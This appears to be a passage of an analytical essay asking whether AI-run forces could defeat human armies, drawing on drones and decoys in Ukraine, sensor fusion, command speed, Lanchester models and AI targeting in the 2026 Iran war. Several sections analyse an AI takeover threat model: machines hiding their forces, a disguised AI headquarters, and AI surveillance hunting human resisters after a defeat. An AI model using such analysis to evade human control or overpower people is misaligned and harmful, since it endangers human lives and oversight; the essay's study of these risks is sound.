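Defenders survive by spreading out and keeping still. According to Lee, Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places. They live in positions of two to four people, mostly underground, and report what they see to drone operators further back.

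Moving is much more dangerous than staying still. A Ukrainian brigade's spokesman told NPR about a group that took four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide every time they heard a drone. Night made it worse because the drones carry heat cameras. Radio Svoboda (2026) reports that pickup trucks drop soldiers one to seven kilometres from their positions, and the soldiers carry their equipment the rest of the way on foot. At the group's pace, the longest of those walks would take 28 hours. Large drones deliver food and ammunition in parcels of up to 20 kg, because the enemy would soon find a supply vehicle.

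Bad weather still helps people hide. Russian troops near Pokrovsk used fog and rain to slip through Ukraine's defences in early November 2025, after a year of failed attempts. They moved in groups of two to eight, crawling between patches of woodland and ruins.

Defenders can still hide, but only in small groups. Valery Zaluzhny, who used to command Ukraine's armed forces, writes that even defenders can no longer gather in large numbers, because drones or artillery destroy them almost at once. This is a serious problem for Biddle's modern system, in which the defender keeps troops in reserve to counterattack. Ukraine's defenders have to spread out their reserves or hold them much further back.

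### Jamming and decoys

Defenders can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but both sides have found ways around this. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Russia began fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals around the start of 2026, which let them threaten supply routes further from the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). A drone that could pick its own targets wouldn't need a link during the attack.

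The Ukrainian drone campaign in early 2026 suggests that jammers and air defences had been protecting much of the area behind Russian lines. Ukraine first used heavy drones to destroy Russian jamming equipment and anti-aircraft systems. Within weeks, its drones could hit targets about 150 km behind the front, up from about 50 km, according to Dnes.bg (2026), citing The Telegraph. However, the drones can't continuously watch all the ground they can strike.

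It's harder to say how much decoys achieve in Ukraine, since an army that has fooled its enemy has good reasons not to publish the figures. Larger deceptions still work. In 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in lorry trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*). A camera could have filmed the trailers all day without revealing what was inside. In a study cited by Small Wars Journal (2025), Singer and the retired Australian general Mick Ryan argue that seeing something isn't the same as understanding it.

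### Software that hides an army

Burdette and colleagues at RAND think AI could thicken the fog of war. According to ScienceBlog, their report describes "fog of war machines", software that plans and runs deception across a whole force. It would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic, and move real troops when no satellite is overhead. It would also reveal some real units at times chosen to confuse the enemy further.

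Geist and Blumenthal had already proposed such machines in *Military Deception* (2019), when both worked at RAND. They argue that the hider starts with better information. An army knows where its own tanks are and can record exactly how they look to cameras and radar, while the enemy has only partial data, some of it false. The army's software could use those records to predict what an enemy would conclude from different arrangements of tanks and decoys, then choose the most misleading one.

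Geist and Blumenthal also suggest that an army constantly mix fake radio signals with its real ones. A program that detects fakes needs real signals for comparison, and the enemy would have few it could trust to be real. Alternatively, the army could arrange vehicles, decoys and signals into a scene that makes no sense to people or machines.

Decoys would defeat the camera and radar in the earlier example. Suppose the defender adds 400 decoys that neither sensor can distinguish from tanks. The final list now contains 81 tanks and 324 decoys, so four out of five weapons would hit decoys. The attacker would need a sensor that can tell the difference, perhaps by measuring engine heat.

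But an attacker with enough cheap drones could attack all 405. Many drones in Ukraine cost only a few hundred dollars, and a decoy that convinces both a camera and a radar could easily cost more than that. Decoys are better value against cruise missiles, which cost far more. Deception also takes people and equipment away from the fighting, and Geist and Blumenthal concede that it does more harm than good if the enemy sees through it.

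Moving between satellite passes would also help little near the front. In April 2025, a Ukrainian drone sergeant said that about 50 drones from the two sides were in the air at any moment, according to Radio Svoboda. A force under that many cameras has few chances to move unseen. RAND's methods seem more useful further back, where an opponent depends on satellites and occasional flights.

### Why a hard problem may be easy in practice

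The RAND report also argues on mathematical grounds that the fog of war will persist, because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard. No known method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time, and most experts doubt that one exists.

For example, suppose three sensors each report 20 vehicles, and software has to decide which reports belong together. It can match the second sensor's reports to the first's in 20! ways (20 × 19 × 18, and so on down to 1), and it has the same choice for the third:

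20! × 20! ≈ 6 × 10^36 possible matchings

A computer that checked a billion billion of these possible matches every second would take about 190 billion years. Good methods avoid checking them all. With two sensors, a method from the 1950s finds the best match quickly, but nobody has found one that reliably does the same for three or more.

ScienceBlog's claim that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer fast enough to matter is true of the hardest large cases. The proof of hardness covers those worst cases, but many battles won't produce them. If the 20 vehicles are five kilometres apart and each sensor is accurate to within 100 metres, every report has only one plausible match and the software can ignore all the other combinations. Lin makes this point about Geist's version of the argument.

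Lin adds that an approximate answer often takes far less computing than a perfect one. Drone crews can work with a list on which one target in ten is wrong. A state trying to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear missiles at once couldn't accept so many mistakes, and Geist's book is mainly about that problem.

Much of the killing in Ukraine doesn't require fusion on this scale. A drone pilot spots a soldier and attacks him, or calls in another drone. The mathematics of fusion matters more to a commander who wants to locate an entire army.

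A defender could try to create hard cases by parking tanks among decoys, so that the sensors' reports overlap, and by sending vehicles along crossing routes. Approximate methods rely on assumptions about what the enemy will do, and a clever opponent would look for ways to violate those assumptions. Geist and Blumenthal note that the fusion systems of 2019 worked fairly well in uncluttered conditions but much worse in difficult ones. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that finding may no longer hold.

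Geist's other argument gives defenders more hope. Some reports will be false, and software can't identify them from the reports alone, because the data it would use to check them might also be false. It needs assumptions about how the enemy behaves that come from outside the reports. Neither more computing power nor greater intelligence removes this problem, although a better analyst may guess right more often.

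### When only one side has the software

If the machines had this software and people didn't, the machines could search every image for human troops and hide their own forces among decoys that human analysts would struggle to sort through.

People could still dig in, spread out, wait for fog and send messages by hand to avoid giving away their position by radio. These methods keep Ukrainian soldiers alive and don't require AI. They would let many soldiers survive but make it hard for them to act together. An army whose soldiers need four hours to walk a kilometre can't quickly reinforce a position under attack.

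The human side could also use some of RAND's methods without human-level AI. An ordinary computer can predict when a satellite will pass overhead, and simple programs can switch decoy transmitters on and off. An army that shut down its advanced AI for fear it would revolt could keep those tools, though its deceptions would be cruder and slower to change.

AI systems might be easy to fool in ways that people aren't. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 paper published by Australia's defence department, described AI as better and much faster than people at finding objects in clutter, but easy to trick. A human-level system should be fooled less often, since by definition it could examine a suspicious image as well as a skilled analyst. But a trick that did work could fool every identical copy of the system.

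Machines would also have more trouble hiding some of the things they depend on. Two soldiers can live in a cellar, but a large data centre needs a big building and a lot of electricity, and it can't move once spotted. Karnofsky's hidden headquarters avoids this problem by looking like ordinary human property, much as Ukraine's trailers looked like ordinary lorries. Once people knew which buildings belonged to the machines, better camouflage software would do little to protect them.

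### Finding resistance after a defeat

If human armies lost, the machines would still have to find the people who kept resisting. One way to look for them would be the phone and camera surveillance that Shulman imagines. RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025) lists AI-enabled repression among the possible effects of military AI.

Resisters are harder to find than tanks because they look and mostly behave like their neighbours. Suppose 40,000 people in a country of 40 million belong to the resistance. A program that classified both resisters and innocent people correctly 99% of the time would identify 39,600 resisters, but it would also accuse about 400,000 innocent people. Human police forces would struggle to investigate so many suspects. Hundreds of thousands of AI workers could read every suspect's messages, but an occupier without legal limits might lock up all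 440,000 without investigating them.

The resistance could stop using phones and meet in person, which would leave the machines much less to read. But where nearly everyone carries a phone, not carrying one could be enough to make a person a suspect.

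## Does faster communication and command decide battles?

Finding an enemy only helps if somebody acts on the report before the enemy moves. In an army, both the report and the order to act on it usually pass through several people. Writers who expect machines to win think machines could cut the resulting delay from hours to seconds.

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that goes through the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. This happened to Iraq in 2003, after American bombing hit headquarters and radio links. By the time Iraqi commanders reacted to a report of US troops, the troops had moved on. But the Americans were also far stronger, so speed explains only part of their advance.

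### Why armies are hierarchies

Suppose a general has 10,000 soldiers and nobody can direct more than five people. The soldiers need 2,000 leaders, who need 400 leaders of their own, and so on up to the general:

10,000 → 2,000 → 400 → 80 → 16 → 4 → 1

With six layers of leaders, if a message takes ten minutes to get through each layer, a soldier's report reaches the general after an hour, and the answer takes another hour to come back. In those two hours, an enemy column driving at 20 km/h would cover 40 km. If each leader could direct a hundred people, two layers would be enough and the round trip would fall to 40 minutes.

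In an October 2025 podcast interview, Scharre asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to imagine a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, to show why the span is so narrow. Most team sports field teams of five to about a dozen players, and a military squad has roughly seven to fourteen soldiers. Armies also limit how many units move independently close together, because the units might shoot each other.

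The two-hour delay only affects decisions that need the general. Under mission command, a squad leader who runs into an ambush can respond at once because he already knows what his commander wants and, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes, how much risk the commander will accept. Some German units worked this way in the world wars, and NATO has since adopted it as its general approach. Human armies therefore already avoid part of the delay that machines would remove. They are still slow when distant units have to act together, for example when a commander moves reserves from a quiet sector to a threatened one.

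### Directing thousands of units at once

Scharre expects one AI system to direct thousands of units. These units could scatter when attacked, leaving no formation to hit, then regroup to strike. Human defenders would have to track every one.

Drones form a swarm only if they adjust to one another. Suppose 1,000 drones each pick one of 1,000 targets at random. The chance that none of them picks a particular target is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, so about 370 targets are left alone while others attract several drones. If the drones share a list of which drone is attacking which target, they can cover all 1,000. This task doesn't need human-level AI, but a human staff would struggle to keep the list up to date as drones crashed and targets moved.

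Chess is clear evidence that better decisions alone can win. Both players have the same pieces and see the same board, yet computers easily beat the best human players. But unlike soldiers, chess pieces always obey and never run out of ammunition, and no part of the board is hidden.

Some Chinese military writers have taken the argument further. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, predicted that combat would become too fast for the human brain to follow, and that people would then have to hand most decisions to machines. He called this point a "singularity", and other writers now speak of a battlefield singularity. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) attributes this prediction to China's defence ministry, but its footnote credits an article by Chen. The prediction is therefore better evidence of one scholar's views than of Chinese policy. The retired American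 general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain have described a similar future, which they call "hyperwar".

Scharre told Rodriguez that commanders in such a war might be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in each exchange of fire. He also quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions.

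Machines already fight at this speed in missile defence. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles when the crew has too little time to respond. According to Scharre, these modes have seen little use in war. Reacting a second sooner can save a ship, but faster decisions may help a brigade less, because it may still need an hour to drive to the next valley.

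A human army that insisted on approving every attack would also be slower than a machine force that didn't, although the machine force might spread a mistake further before anything stopped it. Scharre compares a battlefield singularity to high-frequency trading, where programs react within milliseconds and occasionally cause sudden crashes. Armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading.

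### Jammed links

An AI system can direct thousands of units from one place only if its messages reach them. Scharre (2024) notes that the remotely piloted drones in Ukraine also depend on their communication links. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none.

Whether a message gets through depends largely on its strength compared with the jamming at the receiver. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so:

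jamming ÷ message = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (distance to sender ÷ distance to jammer)²

A swarm of drones could lose contact with headquarters and keep coordinating among its own members, because radio signals are stronger at short range. If all the transmitters are equally powerful, a drone 20 km from its headquarters and 2 km from a jammer receives jamming 100 times stronger than its orders. Messages from another drone 200 metres away arrive 100 times stronger than the jamming. A real jammer may be far more powerful than a drone's transmitter, though radios can also resist jamming by switching frequency or sending a narrow beam.

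The drones would then have to make their own decisions. A small drone can't carry the hardware that runs the largest AI models, so it would need simpler software. Some drones in Ukraine already lock onto the image of a target and finish the attack without a pilot, which requires much less judgement than planning a battle.

The number of messages is also a problem for large swarms. If 1,000 drones all report to each other, they need 999,000 streams. If each reports only to its six nearest neighbours, they need 6,000, but information then has to hop from drone to drone across the swarm. This brings back some of the delay of a hierarchy, though each hop would take a fraction of a second.

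A central headquarters is also a target. According to Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024), a US Army general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and Russia lost one general after another to precision strikes. Unlike a general, an AI commander could keep copies of itself at several sites, but the copies would still need links to the front.

### What headquarters doesn't know

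According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect mission command to persist because commanders are short of information as well as brainpower. Frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI makes both better at using what they know, but doesn't remove that difference. So the researchers don't expect AI to lead armies to put one brilliant machine in charge of everything or to let autonomous swarms decide for themselves.

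A platoon might see that a bridge has cracked while headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming by another road. A smarter headquarters still wouldn't know about the crack until someone reported it, and the platoon couldn't work out the reinforcements' route from what it saw.

Machines could narrow this gap more than people can. A robot could send headquarters its entire camera recording, whereas a sergeant reports only what he thinks matters. But if 10,000 robots each sent video at two megabits a second, headquarters would have to receive 20 gigabits a second over radios that the enemy was jamming. Perfect links would remove much of RAND's reason for keeping mission command, but in a real war most units would have to send summaries, which would leave out some of what they had recorded.

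CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) reports that Russia no longer gives priority to building a single, comprehensive automated command system and is gradually moving towards software that its forces need on the battlefield. This wartime example fits RAND's finding, which comes from theory and history, though Russia may also have found the larger system too expensive or too difficult to build.

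China's armed forces have yet to settle whether to delegate decisions or centralise them. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find that Chinese military writing recognises that future war will place growing demands on human decision-makers. They note that delegating decisions would relieve senior commanders, but that AI also makes it tempting for headquarters to manage everything itself.

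Mission command wouldn't necessarily favour human armies. A machine force could put a copy of its best commander in every unit that could run one, while human armies need years to train good junior officers. So RAND's finding is an argument against one mind steering every drone, but a machine army could be organised in other ways.

### Ammunition, aircraft and lorries

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of an operation. If an attack takes two hours to plan and eight hours to move into place, instant planning cuts the total from ten hours to eight. In a CSIS report on military staffs, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) call the present system too slow for a time when AI agents can act in milliseconds, but that speed doesn't get a tank with a broken track moving again.

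*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes where AI has saved time and where other delays remain. In 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps choose targets. With it, 20 people did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Sensors and networks also improved between 2003 and 2022, so AI may not account for the whole reduction.

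Artillery that finds targets faster runs out of ammunition sooner. A battery with 300 shells that fires ten an hour can continue for 30 hours. If software gave it ten times as many targets and it fired at them all, the shells would last three hours. To arrange resupply, planners need to know each unit's stock, which lorries and crews are free, and which roads are safe. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Army's stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. AI could plan resupply better if it had better reports, but crews would still have to deliver the shells.

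Air operations could gain more from faster planning. The US military allows 72 hours to plan a day's air strikes. Staff choose the targets, match them with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and write detailed orders for everyone involved. They have done much of this in spreadsheets and slides that are hard to keep consistent. By one eyewitness account, the planning delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders can attack urgent targets sooner, but they keep only a few aircraft ready for this.

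Most of those 72 hours go to paperwork and coordination, so AI could greatly reduce them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system to do this, but none exists yet. They think the main obstacle is access to data, which individual units often keep in their own files. A new machine army could avoid this problem by storing its records in one format from the start, but it would still need time to load bombs and repair aircraft.

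### Games, simulations and flight tests

Experiments have mostly covered small parts of a battle. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) at RAND adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic combat vehicles, some driven remotely and some fully autonomous. Players fought two company-sized battles between American and Russian forces, one without the new AI systems and one with them. The rules allowed for countermeasures such as jamming.

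Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely driven ones had clear weaknesses that opponents could easily exploit. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. Two games are too few to measure how much AI helps, and the researchers' own rules set each vehicle's strengths and weaknesses. The experiment is more useful as a record of what players tried when losing vehicles was acceptable.

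In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, another RAND team (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) had AI agents practise simplified attacks on air defences in a Pentagon combat simulator. Strike aircraft learned to work with jammers and decoys, but the learning was inefficient and sometimes collapsed. The team couldn't tell how much computing a realistic battle with dozens of aircraft would need. AI has improved greatly since then, but better algorithms don't add to the data from real missions against air defences, which the team found to be scarce.

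AI pilots have done better in narrower tests. In 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five out of five simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The AI received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real pilot often lacks. In 2023 DARPA flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board, but it didn't say which aircraft won. These tests suggest that machines can react quickly and fly precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether machines could run a campaign.

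There is little evidence on swarms in combat. Israel reportedly used the first true swarm in Gaza in June 2021. In October 2025, Scharre said that the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine weren't really cooperating with each other.

Studies of language models in simulated crises have mostly looked at whether the models escalate, as several did in the experiments Fujimoto and Benz describe. Those studies can't show whether the side that decides faster would win. The studies matter more now that armed forces are adopting these models. CNAS (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, and that China's military is looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems.

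A fast warning is also only as reliable as the reports it is based on. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that the KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they fed the system bogus ones. A modern system could analyse such reports in seconds and still be wrong, and nobody could test it on a large number of real surprise attacks.

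Jamming could make this worse by cutting off the people who might check the target. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a system recommends lethal fire with 98.7% confidence, but jamming prevents an American officer in Europe from reaching soldiers who could see the target. A system that can still fire after losing contact with human observers is a realistic danger.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

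The American campaign against Iran is the largest real test so far of using AI to speed up command. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

Central Command has confirmed that it used AI but hasn't named the tools, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). The more specific claims come from unnamed people. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays some of them from The Washington Post, and *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (Cumhuriyet, 2026) reports another, that the US military used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in its attacks on Iran.

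| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI helped screen incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on checking it | Central Command's spokesman, on the record |
| AI can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but people always decide what to shoot | Admiral Cooper, on the record |
| Forces used the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude running on it | Unnamed people familiar with the operation |
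| Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them | Two unnamed sources |
| Forces used Grok in the strikes | A senior Pentagon official |

The reports about Claude fit what the government did in public. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The order is good evidence that agencies were using the model, but it doesn't show what Claude did in Iran.

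It's unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. Planners had compiled a target list before the war, and the number of strikes also depended on the aircraft and missiles within range. US forces had hit about 13,000 targets after a month, an average of roughly 430 a day, so the first day was exceptional.

Speed also left less time to check targets. If a team of 20, split across two 12-hour shifts, had reviewed all 1,000 targets on the first day, it would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time for each. Denzel's *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) argues that headquarters now have a greater shortage of people willing to say no than of time. The person who gives final approval also depends on what the software has selected. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) argues that these systems not only speed up decisions but also move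 part of the thinking from people to machines.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab added to this worry. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, though his view isn't evidence that AI chose the target.

The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day but didn't end the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Khamenei's son led the country and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

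The war is poor evidence of how a machine army would fare, because people commanded both sides and the United States wanted Iran to change its behaviour. A force that only wanted to destroy its opponent's army wouldn't need the opponent's agreement, but it would still have to hit missiles and launchers like the ones Iran kept using after thousands of strikes.

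## How much of the defender's advantage would be left?

Even if an army finds its enemies and gives orders faster, it still has to drive them off the ground they hold. Military analysts often use equations that Lanchester published in 1916 to estimate how many attackers this takes. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) calls the method of computing losses one of the most critical parts of any combat model and notes that modellers widely use Lanchester's equations for it.

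### Why numbers count twice

Lanchester's best-known case has two forces that can see each other and aim. Each fighter destroys enemies at a steady rate, so a side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are. Extra fighters therefore help in two ways. They destroy the enemy faster, and they give the enemy more targets to get through. The result is the square law:

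fighting strength = quality × (number of fighters)²

Quality here is the rate at which one fighter destroys enemies. The side with more strength wins and is left with the difference between the two strengths. *The War Through the Lens of Mathematics* concludes that having twice as many soldiers is better than having soldiers who are twice as effective.

The law also shows why attackers gain from choosing where to fight. Two equal forces of 100 would destroy each other. But if one force catches the other split into two groups of 50 and fights them one at a time, it beats the first with √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 fighters left and the second with about 71 left.

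Burdette and colleagues at RAND applied the law to future air forces. In their example, as ScienceBlog describes it, one side has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as deadly as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper, simpler drones.

- The 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The 950 drones have a strength of 1 × 950² = 902,500.

The drones win with √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 survivors. They lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300, a little over two for one. A fighter that is nine times as deadly destroys nine enemies for each loss only when the two sides have equal numbers, and here the fighters start out heavily outnumbered.

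ScienceBlog says that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", which is true only because the equations don't include chance. The margin is also fairly thin, since 900 drones would produce a draw and 850 would lose, with about 99 of the fighters surviving.

In a historical case from the report, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly the same nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. By the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have been enough to match the jets. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

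One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for an upper limit on the advantage. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which China's aircraft faced opponents with an advantage of 27 to 1. But the weaker side would need only about 5.2 times as many aircraft to cancel even that advantage. The article concludes that success in a future air campaign will depend on numbers, persistence and technical quality, "probably in that order".

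### Whether the cheaper force really wins

A side can outnumber its enemy only if it can afford to. At RAND's price ratio of 4.7 to one, 950 robotic fighters similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost as much as 202 of China's crewed J-20s. If each of the 300 better aircraft cost the same as a J-20, the winning side's 950 aircraft would have cost about a third less than the losing side's 300.

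Some of the saving comes from leaving out the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to keep crews in practice. But the 300 better aircraft in the example are also autonomous, so their owner would save on the same things. The price ratio also doesn't show that a Valkyrie is at least one-ninth as deadly as its opponent.

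A force three times as large takes up more space, which may be why RAND recommends exploring expendable aircraft that don't need runways. The researchers still expect expensive systems to keep important roles, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

A more serious problem is that air combat doesn't seem to follow the square law. Records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea don't show the extra benefit from massing aircraft that the law predicts. Lanchester had a second, linear law for fights that break up into duels, where a larger force can't bring all its weapons to bear:

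fighting strength = quality × number of fighters

Under this law, the 300 better fighters have a strength of 2,700 against their opponent's 950, and they win with about 194 left. The opponent would need more than 2,700 drones to beat them, and 2,700 drones would cost as much as 574 J-20s. So RAND's conclusion that the cheaper force wins depends on which law applies.

Machines that coordinate well might fit the square law better than human pilots have. The law assumes that each fighter finds a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. A shared list of targets would help with that, whereas pilots in a dogfight mostly see what is in front of them. If so, good coordination would make having many cheap fighters more valuable than it was in past air battles, but no air force has tested this in a war.

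### What hiding is worth

Both laws so far describe forces that can find their targets. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) adapted the equations to guerrillas attacking regular troops from hiding. He showed that the guerrillas could beat a force with more men and better weapons overall. The regulars could win with suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but he found that it would be extremely difficult to reduce the large numbers of troops that successful campaigns against guerrillas had needed.

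In an assault on a prepared position, the defenders are the ones hiding. Suppose 100 defenders hide among N possible hiding places, such as cellars, ditches and clumps of trees. The attackers can't tell which are occupied, so they spread their fire over all of them. Suppose also that all fighters on both sides fire at the same rate, and that a shot at an occupied hiding place is as likely to hit as a shot at an attacker.

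- The defenders can see the attackers, so the attackers' losses per minute depend only on how many defenders are left.
- The defenders' losses per minute depend on how many attackers are left, multiplied by the share of the N positions that still hold a defender.

As defenders die, more of the attackers' fire lands on empty positions. Adding up the losses on both sides gives the number at which neither side wins:

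attackers needed = √(2 × number of defenders × N)

Anything above this number is enough to win. With 1,000 possible positions, the attackers need more than 447, and with 200 positions they need more than 200.

Attackers do better when they can see the results of their fire. If a drone films each hit, they can stop wasting shots on positions they have already hit, and the 2 drops out of the formula. The table gives the break-even number for both cases against 100 defenders.

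| Possible positions | Attackers don't know what they have hit | Attackers cross off positions they have hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 447 | 316 |
| 500 | 316 | 224 |
| 200 | 200 | 141 |
| 100 (every position occupied) | 141 | 100 |

In the last row, the attackers know where every defender is and can see what they have hit, so hiding no longer protects anyone. The attackers need only slightly more than 100, the same number the square law gives.

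In this model, attackers who fire blind must outnumber 100 defenders three to one when the defenders could be in any of 450 positions. This gives some idea of how much of such an advantage could come from hiding alone, though the three-to-one rule didn't come from this calculation. Even imperfect surveillance reduces the advantage, since ruling out 800 of 1,000 positions cuts the attackers needed from 447 to 200.

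Decoys have the opposite effect. If sensors have found all 100 defenders but can't tell them from 400 decoys, the attacker has 500 positions to attack, and the number of attackers needed rises to between 224 and 316.

Defenders who have been found may still have cover. If a soldier in a bunker is four times as hard to kill as an attacker in the open, the attackers need √4 = 2 times as many as they would if the defenders had no cover, or about 200 against 100 located defenders. Cover alone would require a three-to-one advantage only if it made the defenders nine times as hard to kill. A drone that can fly through the bunker's door removes much of that protection. A minefield still works even when the attackers know where every defender is.

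The model leaves out a great deal, including retreat, ammunition shortages and reinforcements, and it assumes that the fight continues until everyone on one side is dead. Schaffer (1968), also at RAND, added supporting weapons and troop discipline or morale to equations for small guerrilla fights, and let the effectiveness of weapons change during the fight. He still considered his models unable to predict how an insurgency would end, but thought they were useful for checking whether claims about casualties were credible. Deitchman's equations are likewise better for comparing situations than for forecasting a battle.

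### Many small units, and many more of them

Attackers also choose where to fight, and small units give them more options. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies this with a game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. In the basic version, the player who sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

Suppose each player has a total strength of 12 and there are three battlefields. A defender with three units of strength 4 can arrange them in only three basic ways: 4-4-4, 8-4-0 or 12-0-0. An attacker with twelve units of strength 1 can answer 4-4-4 with 5-5-2 and win two of the three battlefields. If the attacker could see the defender's arrangement, it could always win at least two.

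Grana and colleagues found that a force of many small units can exploit an opponent with larger ones, but that this advantage shrinks as the forces grow. The advantage survives random breakdowns, and it persists at any force size if a force needs several different capabilities whose value varies between battlefields. They recommend more realistic games with, for example, weapons that run out and reusable sensors. Their result helps machines most if human armies stay organised in large units, but Ukraine's army already avoids using large units near the front.

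Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined the effect of size more generally in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given amount of defence. In their simple models of both ground invasions and attacks on software, more investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

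A made-up invasion shows how this can happen. The defenders spread out evenly along a 100 km border. The attackers gather at one point, but only 30 of their units can fight there at once, and they need at least 20 units to capture the capital after they break through.

- With 10 units on each side, the attackers can slip through a gap but are too few to take the capital.
- With 100 units on each side, one defender covers each kilometre, and the attackers outnumber that defender by 30 to one.
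- With 1,000 on each side, the attackers' advantage at the crossing point falls to three to one.
- With 3,000 on each side, the two forces there are equal.

Growth first gives the attackers enough units to exploit a gap, then gives the defenders enough to close every gap.

The same pattern appears in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has about 9 to use. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Even one flaw may be enough for an attacker, but if AI helped both sides search, break-ins could eventually become much harder. This fits RAND's findings on computer networks.

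If AI lets both sides field far more machines, this argument gives defenders some hope. But flying drones can crowd together more densely than tanks, so a defender would need many more units to cover a front against them. The argument also applies only if both sides grow, so a human army that kept its current forces while the machines multiplied theirs would not benefit.

### Assaults in Ukraine

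The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of how cheap drones affect the defender's advantage, because both sides have enormous numbers of them. The front has mostly moved slowly. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces gained 4,168 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1% of Ukraine's area. Ukraine's military put Russian casualties that year at about 427,000, or about 102 killed or wounded for each square kilometre. Russia took somewhat more ground in 2025, with similar reported casualties.

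Drones have since caused a larger share of those losses. By Ukraine's count, they killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers in the first nine months of 2026.

These figures come from one side in the war, and they include soldiers who weren't attacking. Mines and artillery also killed many attackers, particularly in 2024. Even so, few armies have suffered this many casualties to gain so little ground.

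Cheap drones seem to have helped defenders so far, because attackers have to move in the open. The crews who fly most of the drones also sit further back, so attackers who find a forward position haven't found the people killing them. In Deitchman's model, this means that the defenders in front spot the attackers, while the fire comes from elsewhere.

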